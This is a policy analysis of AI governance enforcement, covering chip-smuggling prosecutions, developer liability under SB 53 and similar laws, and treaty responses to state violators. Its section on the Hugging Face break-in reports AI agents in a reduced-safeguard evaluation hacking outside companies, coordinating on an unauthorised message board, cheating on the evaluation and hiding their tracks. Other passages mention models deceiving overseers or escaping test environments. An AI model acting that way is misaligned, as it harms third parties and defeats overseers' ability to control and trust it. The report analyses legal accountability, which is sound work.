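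The payments could have been another warning. Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies, which would not normally buy that much AI hardware for themselves. A chip registry that recorded who paid as well as who took delivery would have given officials a reason to question the payments.

A leak of 27 servers, at the usual eight chips each, would involve 216 H100s. At 50 per cent utilisation, those chips could reach the strictest proposed training cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 108 days.

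### How much smuggling reaches a court?

Lui's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per H100. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case and the $300 million in Lui's case would together buy very roughly 80,000 H100s, in nearly 10,000 servers.

That would be about 12 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate has a wide range, so the share could be anywhere from 5 to 28 per cent.

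These percentages are rough. The share is too high if some of the $2.5 billion in servers did not go to China. Newer chips such as the B200 provide more computing power per dollar than the H100, which would make the share too low. Including smaller cases would also raise it somewhat. The Los Angeles Times mentions a 2025 case in California involving tens of millions of dollars, and Mondaq describes charges against four people in Florida. More charges over shipments before 2026 will probably follow.

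The number of servers is uncertain even within the Super Micro case. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's release spoke of "hundreds of servers", but *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, has "significant quantities" in the corresponding quotation. The vaguer wording looks safer because, at Lui's price, the $510 million in shipments alone would be about 1,800 servers.

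Far fewer chips have been recovered than prosecutors have traced in these cases. The 56 servers in Taiwan would contain 448 chips if each held the usual eight. The Justice Department's release on Super Micro mentions no recovered servers. A conviction may discourage other smugglers, but it leaves the chips with the buyer.

### Years from shipment to charge

The delays are long compared with a training run. The table includes a Texas case in which the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) accused Benlin Yuan of conspiring to violate export controls.

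| Case | Alleged conduct began | Latest alleged conduct | First charges | Months from start to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | October 2023 | December 2025 | March 2026 | 29 |
| Lui | 2023 | 2024 | End of September 2026 | 33 to 45 |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Early 2026 | August 2026 | 18 |
| Yuan | November 2023 | Continuing when charged | November 2025 | 25 |

Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a conspiracy can run for months before anyone notices it, and prosecutors need time to collect records from several countries. They may also wait to identify more of the people involved. But the chips' new owner can use them throughout the delay. Prosecutors announced the charges ten months after the servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025. At Lui's price, those servers would contain about 14,500 H100s, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days if they worked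 together at 50 per cent utilisation.

The same chips would need more than four years to reach the highest proposed cap, 10²⁷ FLOP. An investigation lasting two or three years could still interrupt a violation on that scale, if the authorities could then gain access to the chips. American authorities would need the Chinese government's help to gain access to chips in China.

### Does smuggling still pay?

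A simple test of deterrence compares what a smuggler expects to lose with what he expects to gain. If p is the chance of punishment, S is what the punishment would cost him in money, and G is his gain, then smuggling is a bad bet when:

p × S > G

Suppose, for illustration, that a broker can make $2 million from a deal and would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction and prison. The deal isn't worth it to him if the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent. At 12 per cent, the expected punishment is equivalent to losing $1.2 million, which leaves him ahead by $800,000.

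The 12 per cent is the share of smuggled computing power in the two American cases, which is only a crude substitute for a broker's chance of punishment. Large schemes are easier to notice, so the risk for a small one may be lower. Some defendants will also win at trial or stay beyond the court's reach. But someone who keeps smuggling takes the risk repeatedly. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught on each of 20 independent shipments, he would have a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

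Punishment deters less when it is delayed. If the broker discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year and expects punishment after 29 months, the $10 million punishment is equivalent to losing about $7.9 million today. The chance of punishment then has to exceed 25 per cent to deter him. Also confiscating his $2 million profit would help. If there were no delay, confiscation would lower the required chance to about 17 per cent.

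Raising the maximum sentence, already 20 years, would probably deter less smuggling than catching more smugglers would. A broker who thinks nobody will catch him has little reason to care whether the maximum is 20 years or 30. The Justice Department says the alleged Super Micro scheme became more brazen over time, as one would expect if those involved had come to believe that the checks did not work.

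A more serious problem for deterrence is that a Chinese company receiving the chips is largely beyond the reach of American prosecutors and can pay its brokers more if their work becomes riskier. In the example, doubling the broker's gain to $4 million raises the chance of punishment needed to deter him from 20 to 40 per cent. The extra $2 million would add only 0.4 per cent to the price of a $510 million delivery. A modest increase in prosecutions could therefore make smuggling slightly more expensive without deterring much of it.

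Legal sales could reduce the gain from smuggling, since few buyers would pay a smuggler's premium for chips they could order openly. President Trump announced in late 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times. The H200 is one of the chips in the Super Micro indictment. But selling China more chips would defeat the purpose of the controls if the aim was to limit its computing power. Making diverted chips harder to use would reduce the gain without that drawback, though the location checks in the Chip Security Act would not do this by themselves.

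A higher payment would not tempt everyone. A senior manager at Nvidia or Super Micro has a career, a salary and probably company shares, and so would lose much more if punished than a broker with a rented warehouse would. In both the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, insiders allegedly helped defeat the checks. Prosecuting insiders may therefore deter more smuggling than prosecuting the same number of freight agents, who are easier to replace.

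Manufacturers should be even easier to deter. Suppose a company sells $500 million worth of servers to a front company and makes a 10 per cent profit, or $50 million. The civil fine could be as high as twice the transaction's value, or $1 billion. Even a 5 per cent chance of that fine would cancel the expected profit and give the company good reason to pay for independent inspections. The actual chance of a fine that large may be well below 5 per cent. In the Super Micro and Taiwan cases, prosecutors have charged individuals but not the manufacturers.

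## Could AI developers and their executives be prosecuted for breaking safety commitments?

Skipping a safety test that a company has promised to run is generally not a crime, although lying to investors about the test might be. California, New York and the European Union have laws that turn some developers' safety promises into legal duties, but the penalties are fines. By contrast, shipping a restricted AI chip to China without a licence is a crime if the shipper knows it is illegal.

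### What the AI laws punish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this.

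| Law | Who is liable | For what | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers | Breaking their own safety plan, false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act | Large developers with models in New York | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York's Attorney General |
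| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Breaching its duties, or refusing information or access | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Banned uses of AI | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mostly national authorities |

None of these laws itself creates a crime. But *Article 99* of the European Union's AI Act leaves member states to set penalties for companies that supply or use AI systems, so a country could make some of them criminal.

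The American fines are small. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the smallest company it covers would earn in under 18 hours. Suppose skipping a test let that company release a product a week early, and the extra week was worth $5 million. The maximum fine would equal only a fifth of the gain, even if the Attorney General were certain to discover the violation and win the case.

Both states started with higher maximum penalties. A California Assembly committee analysis records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original act also required a yearly audit and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The removal of that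 ban probably matters more than the lower penalties, because it was the only one of these American rules that addressed whether a model was safe enough to release. The rest mostly concern whether the developer published a plan, followed it and told the truth.

Some lawmakers have considered criminal penalties. A draft of California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have made developers certify their compliance under oath, expanding the crime of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary. Legislators removed this provision before the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Italy's AI law of September 2025 authorised its government to create offences for failing to adopt safety measures when producing or using AI systems, if the failure puts lives or national security in concrete danger. In Tennessee, SB 1493, as introduced in December 2025, would make it a felony to knowingly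 train an AI system to encourage suicide or to act as an emotional companion. The bill would ban a type of training, but it concerns chatbots' effects on their users, not compute or catastrophic risk. Only the Californian draft dealt with developers' statements about their own compliance, and it would have punished lying about compliance rather than failing to comply.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

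In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards at that level in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

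OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report it published with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

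The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not bring the case itself, because SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue.

If the Attorney General did sue, the court would have to decide what OpenAI's plan required, and OpenAI wrote both the plan and the clarification. A developer can also lawfully weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A criminal case would be even harder to win, because the prosecution would have to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Calvin may well be right about the wording, but a jury could still find OpenAI's reading plausible enough to leave reasonable doubt.

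### How much must a developer have known?

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind. Few developers want their models to hurt anyone, so a prosecutor would usually have to prove recklessness, meaning that the defendant knew of a serious risk and consciously ignored it. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, uses three older cases to show how much a defendant must have known.

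Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. In Arizona, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, but they charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

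A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of involuntary manslaughter and second-degree murder after two large dogs she kept killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other dogs or were out of control. People had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The long dispute over the murder charge was about whether she knew that she was endangering someone's life.

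A developer with only a general belief that AI is dangerous would be closer to Ford than to Knoller. A series of internal reports that a particular model kept escaping from its test environment would be much more like the warnings Knoller received about the dogs. Just Security rates developers' current risk of prosecution as low but expects it to rise as the dangers become better understood.

Convicting a developer for a crime that a customer commits with its model is harder still, because prosecutors would generally have to prove that the developer meant to help. The US government charged FedEx with continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. It did win convictions against managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff had edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting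 past the site's rules. A senior Justice Department official said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital currencies, but added that the law is neutral between technologies.

### Reaching the company and its executives

Because a company has no mind of its own, US and English law hold it criminally liable through the guilt of someone who works there. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1909 *New York Central* decision made a company criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. English law is narrower and requires the guilty person to be a senior manager acting within their authority, as Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

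Under the responsible corporate officer rule, an executive can be convicted for the company's offence. In *Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. In *Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, whose company had stored food in a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man took part in the violation or knew about it, only that he had the authority to prevent it. An officer who shows that he was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

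Park was fined $250, but prison is also possible. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg-company executives to three months each after their eggs spread salmonella. The rule used in these cases would suit an AI developer's chief executive quite well, since the chief executive decides how much time and money goes into safety. But it requires an underlying offence. Food and drug law supplied one in these cases, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only civil fines.

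The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a report that breaks the rules carries up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to 20. Congress could similarly require AI executives to certify that their company had followed its safety plan. A jury would then decide whether the executive lied, which is usually easier than deciding whether a model was safe.

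An executive who signs a false certificate can still claim not to have known it was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud. A safety certificate would therefore work better if the people who ran the tests also had to sign for the parts they ran.

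Britain has dealt with the difficulty of attributing a guilty mind to an organisation by creating failure-to-prevent offences, which make an organisation guilty of failing to prevent someone else's crime. The newest, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, covers fraud. Prosecutors have to show that an employee, agent or other associate of a large organisation committed fraud for the organisation's benefit. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under section 199, the organisation is fined, but its executives do not go to prison.

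### Two ways to close the gap

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, wants to adapt section 199 to AI. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute;
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, where deployment includes using it inside the company.

The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove knowledge or intent on the part of the AI system, or identify which human crime its behaviour most resembled.

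The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would instead extend the existing rule that treats an employee's conduct as the company's own. He argues that the law should treat an AI system's conduct the same way if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. All the ordinary crimes would then apply, and courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

Diamantis's approach has the advantage of using existing crimes that courts have spent decades defining. Slabe objects that it ignores a company's precautions, because the employee rule makes careful and careless companies equally guilty. He also expects a pattern of conduct to be difficult and expensive to prove. The first objection seems stronger, because companies have less reason to invest in safeguards that don't affect the verdict, although judges could still consider them in sentencing.

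Both proposals target the company. Slabe argues that a conviction, unlike damages, would publicly condemn the conduct. It would also allow a court to order the company to withdraw a model, or to put the company on probation while it built a proper compliance programme. The offence he proposes doesn't provide for jailing executives, though he helped to introduce a workplace manslaughter offence in Australia under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work.

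### Who committed the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. They also hacked at least one other company, and were trying to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

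SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds involve a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' efforts to hide what they had done might qualify, depending on what OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that the new state laws arguably did not require a report. California could also try to show that OpenAI broke its own safety plan, which must cover risks from internal use, but it could win only a civil fine.

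The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Nothing in Slabe's account suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to break into Hugging Face. If no employee committed an offence, prosecutors cannot attribute one to the company under the *New York Central* rule or hold an executive liable for it under the responsible corporate officer rule.

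On Diamantis's approach, the break-in would count as OpenAI's own act if the agents were doing their job and acting partly for OpenAI's benefit. They were plausibly doing their job, because OpenAI had set the task they were working on, and American companies can be liable even for employees who disobey instructions. It is doubtful that they were acting for OpenAI's benefit, because a company runs an evaluation to learn what its models can do, and an agent that cheats prevents it from finding out. The state of mind might be easier to prove than Slabe fears, since hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack and tried to hide it.

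Whether the offence Slabe proposes would apply depends first on its damage threshold, for which he suggests no figure. If the threshold were $1 billion, the level SB 53 treats as catastrophic, there would be no case. The federal hacking law makes some intrusions felonies once losses reach $5,000, which Hugging Face could easily have spent on its investigation. Slabe's definition of deployment would probably cover the evaluation because it includes internal use, whereas SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when outsiders can use it.

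OpenAI would then have to prove that its precautions were reasonable, and explain why it had reduced the safeguards and what it had put in their place. It could argue that its precautions were no worse than other companies', since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions. But *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 negligence case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A jury could similarly compare the cost of sealing a test environment with the damage the agents might have done.

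Slabe's offence seems to fit the incident better than Diamantis's rule or current law, provided the threshold is low. A court would hear evidence about the safeguards in public, even if it did not convict. So far, that evidence has come mainly from OpenAI's own report and from investigators working with its permission. Hugging Face did not sue, and instead worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

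### Guilt without a guilty mind

Slabe argues that convicting a company for what its software did would not be punishment without fault, because the company would be guilty of its own carelessness. He describes the offence as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. He rejects strict criminal liability, under which precautions would be no defence, partly because the Supreme Court has largely confined it to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

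The reversed burden may cause more trouble in the US than in Britain. US prosecutors must prove every element of a crime, but a legislature can make the defendant prove a separate defence. A company would argue that carelessness is the core of this offence, so the prosecution should have to prove it. Slabe reverses the burden because the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. That reason is persuasive when the penalty is a fine on a corporation with a large legal department, but it would be much less persuasive if an executive could go to prison.

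### Can a jury tell what was reasonable?

People must be able to know what a criminal law forbids, and the phrase "reasonable precautions" gives an AI developer little guidance. Juries judge reasonable care in workplace death cases, but there they can usually draw on settled practice, while AI developers' practices change every few months.

Official guidance would help, and Britain published some before section 199 came into force. Kierans and colleagues say that courts deciding whether an AI company was negligent could already look to voluntary standards, such as the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They also warn against relying on a checklist. In Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, formal compliance allowed people to overlook safety problems they preferred not to know about.

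It would be unfair to jail someone for breaching a plan as vague as the Preparedness Framework apparently is. That objection hardly applies to clearly defined offences, such as training a model above a fixed compute cap, deleting test records or falsely telling a regulator that a test took place.

### Would companies stop looking?

The most worrying objection is that liability could make developers learn less about their own models. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about civil claims for damages in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that fear being sued have a reason not to investigate poorly understood risks or disclose what they find, even though society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. Criminal liability could make this worse, because an internal memo about a danger is the kind of evidence a prosecutor needs to prove recklessness.

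How much worse depends on the offence. The table shows the likely result if a model causes serious harm and the case gets to court.

| What the company did beforehand | Recklessness offence | Slabe's offence | Strict civil liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested for the risk | Probably not guilty, unless it avoided finding out on purpose | Probably guilty | Pays damages |
| Found the risk and ignored it | Guilty | Guilty | Pays damages |
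| Tested properly and missed the risk | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Pays damages |
| Found the risk and took reasonable precautions | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Pays damages |

Under a recklessness offence, a company may be less likely to be convicted if it never tests for risks. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to show that the ignorance was deliberate. Slabe's offence largely removes this advantage, since a company without test records would struggle to prove due diligence. This is probably the best argument for reversing the burden of proof.

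Criminal liability would do less to encourage disclosure. Anthropic found its own three intrusions only because it reviewed past evaluations after the Hugging Face break-in. If each intrusion could have led to a prosecution, its lawyers might have advised against publishing the results, or even against the review. A law could reduce this danger by requiring companies to report incidents and being more lenient with those that report promptly. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules would solve the problem, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly.

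### Research and useful products

Prosecutions might also discourage useful work. Slabe accepts this as a reason not to convict careful companies, because AI has a much wider range of benefits than an activity like transporting nuclear waste. He thinks a responsible developer would have little to worry about, which is a little too confident. A developer could not be sure beforehand what a jury would call reasonable, and even a successful defence could take years and expose trade secrets.

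A badly drafted law might discourage safety research in particular. Evaluators sometimes have to reduce a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, as OpenAI had done before the break-in, and companies might respond to such a law by running fewer of these tests. The harm threshold gives some protection, because a dangerous result inside a sealed environment would injure nobody and so could not be an offence. The law would mainly penalise evaluations that cause harm outside that environment, which is roughly what it should do.

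### Suing instead

The main alternative to prosecution is to let victims sue without having to prove carelessness. This rule, called strict liability, already applies to people who keep wild animals or store explosives near houses, and the law professor Gabriel Weil would extend it to frontier AI. It avoids most of the arguments about the defendant's state of mind and whether they took reasonable precautions. Unlike a prison sentence, it also compensates the victims.

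The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP pay for catastrophic harm. It defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether from one event or accumulated over any 12 months. A developer could not argue in its defense that its model "acted on its own", or shift its liability to customers through contracts. If it released a model's weights, it would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes that other people caused with them.

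These thresholds would exclude something like the Hugging Face break-in unless it had disrupted critical infrastructure. Weil's version would cover any damage the agents caused, but only if the victim sued. A small company that depends on the rest of the industry may prefer to stay on good terms with OpenAI rather than sue, whereas a prosecutor doesn't need OpenAI's goodwill.

Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence to strict liability because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. When a model does something that would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it, he would let the victim take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This seems a reasonable compromise, and it would have helped Hugging Face if the company had wanted to sue.

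Civil claims also have weaknesses. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a victim may never discover that an AI model was involved, that cases can take years or decades, and that most settle before a court sets a precedent. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a $50 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm, twice its cost. But a company with assets of $10 billion would save only $10 million in expected damages, so it might not take the precaution.

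Compulsory insurance could help with the smaller catastrophes. For the largest, the threat of prison would give executives a personal reason to prevent a disaster even if they knew the company could never pay for it. That is a good argument for keeping some criminal liability for executives alongside civil claims.

Strict civil liability and Slabe's offence both require harm, so a developer that skipped every test it had promised but caused none would not be liable under either. SB 53 does cover that developer, but only with a fine it could earn back in a day. American banking law is stricter. Slabe notes that wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme is a federal crime, and TD Bank pleaded guilty over such a failure in 2024. Congress could similarly make it a crime to wilfully abandon a required AI safety programme. Prosecutors could then act before a disaster,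 but they would have to prove wilfulness. Someone would also have to inspect the company often enough to notice that the programme had stopped, as bank examiners do.

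## What can be done when the violator is a government?

A government can use its police and courts against a company that carries out an illegal training run, but it is unlikely to use them if its own army ordered the run. A treaty therefore has to require each government to punish violators within its jurisdiction, and also has to give other governments a way to respond when the state itself is responsible.

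### Turning a treaty into criminal law

The Chemical Weapons Convention directly binds only governments, so Article VII requires each member to pass criminal laws that apply the treaty's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory and to its citizens abroad. Members must also give each other legal assistance and tell the OPCW which measures they have taken. More than 20 years after the treaty took effect, dozens of members still had not passed all the basic legislation.

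The 1998 US law that lets the President refuse an inspection also makes it a crime to knowingly make, possess or use a chemical weapon. Offenders can go to prison for any number of years. If the weapon kills someone, the sentence is life imprisonment or death.

The best-known prosecution under this law had little to do with arms control. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

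The law's wording seemed to cover Bond, because it treated almost any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner had a peaceful purpose. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with her. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant a law about chemical warfare to cover an ordinary local assault. The other three thought the law did cover her but was unconstitutional as applied to such a case. The majority did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

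The decision did the treaty little harm, since Pennsylvania could prosecute poisoners under its own laws. But it shows that a national court can narrow a treaty crime without consulting the other members. A judge could narrow a law against "dangerous AI activities" in the same way, but would find it much harder to read an exception into a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The constitutional question would probably matter less too, because large training runs are commercial activities that Congress can regulate without a treaty.

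The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make each country create or empower an agency to penalise restricted AI research, with penalties that are proportionate but severe enough to deter. This clause is weaker than Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It does not require criminal penalties, and it covers research but not illegal training runs or hidden chips, which governments would only have to prohibit and prevent. It also does not extend to citizens working abroad, although an engineer can operate chips in another country from a laptop. Negotiators could fix all of this by borrowing the Convention's wording.

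Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An international court could then try people whose own government protected them. However, neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court.

### What did breaking the chemical weapons treaty cost Syria?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States had threatened to bomb Syria in response, and Russia helped negotiate Syria's accession as an alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but its forces went on using chemical weapons.

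| Date | What happened | What it cost Syria |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Syria joined the treaty | Its declared weapons, though it avoided the threatened strikes |
| 2016 and 2017 | A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government for four attacks | Condemnation, but no UN sanctions |
| April 2017 | The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an air base | Damage to the base |
| April 2018 | The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites | Damage to the sites |
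| April 2020 | The OPCW blamed the air force for three attacks in March 2017 | Condemnation, then a 90-day deadline to declare what it had hidden |
| April 2021 | OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights | Its votes, and the right to hold office or join the Executive Council |

In 2013 the UN Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its obligations. Imposing them required another vote, and Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Later that year Russia also blocked renewal of the joint investigation.

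The OPCW's members then got around the veto by voting 82 to 24, in June 2018, to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This led to the findings of 2020. Syria missed the deadline that followed, and members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights. Russia opposed the suspension but had no veto. The decision needed a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against, and got 85 per cent.

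This was an achievement for the OPCW, but the penalty was small. Syria lost its vote, one of 193, seven years after the first of the attacks for which investigators had blamed it. It remained a member and still had to admit inspectors. Keeping it in was sensible, since expelling a violator would free it from the rules, but the OPCW had little else to take away. Individual governments went further. In 2017, for example, the United States sanctioned 271 employees of Syria's chemical weapons research centre.

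Syria gave up a large part of its chemical arsenal only at the start, when it faced a credible threat of force and had an acceptable way to avoid it. Even then, disarmament was partial, because inspectors could supervise the destruction of only what Syria declared. The later air strikes did not lead to comparable disarmament.

Prosecuting Syria's leaders was also difficult. Russia and China vetoed a referral to the International Criminal Court in 2014. French judges issued a warrant for President Bashar al-Assad over the Ghouta attack, but France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he had been a sitting head of state when it was issued. The court accepted that judges could now issue a new warrant, since rebels had overthrown him in December 2024. Careful findings of responsibility may therefore be worth more than they seem while a government is still in power, because they preserve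 evidence for later trials. However, the prospect of a later trial is a weak deterrent for a leader who expects to stay in office.

### The response in the draft AI agreement

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. The accuser could take an inadequate explanation to the Executive Council, which could order a challenge inspection. If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

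As with inspections, a finding would need the agreement of both of the Council's initial members, the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself or a country it wanted to protect. The OPCW could not have suspended Syria under such a rule if Russia had held one of the two seats. The procedure might still work well against a smaller country that both powers wanted to stop.

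However, a country would not need the Council's permission to take a Protective Action. Any member with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to try, could act alone if the action was necessary and proportionate. Oddly, this means China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American strike on the same building. The Council would review the strike, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could presumably block any criticism.

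Scher and colleagues want countries to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in emergencies or when time is short. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, time would nearly always be short. An accused country would have five days to explain itself and, if the Council immediately ordered an inspection, another 24 hours to let inspectors in. In those six days, 100,000 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 25 times the cap. A nervous government could easily decide that waiting was too dangerous.

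To limit the danger, the draft would require the attacker to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, minimise harm to civilians and claim no territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a justified action. But a government whose data centre had just been bombed would be unlikely to accept that the action was justified, and a country that had never signed the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate.

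The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Treating a training run as grounds for self-defence would stretch that right a long way, even if the run were as dangerous as the draft assumes.

Scher and colleagues reply that governments will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state openly the conditions for using force. This is reasonable, since a clear threat may deter more than a vague one and an agreed limit may restrain some attackers. But their precedents include strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be much less credible. Force can also reduce what inspectors can see, as when Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the 2025 strikes.

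### Countries that never join, or leave

Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need permission to sell these countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. This gives governments a much better reason to comply than the loss of a vote did. But it would work slowly against a country with a large stock of chips, and less well against one that could make its own.

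Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would be unlikely to let it join an AI agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues would give Taiwan the same status it has under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a member, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

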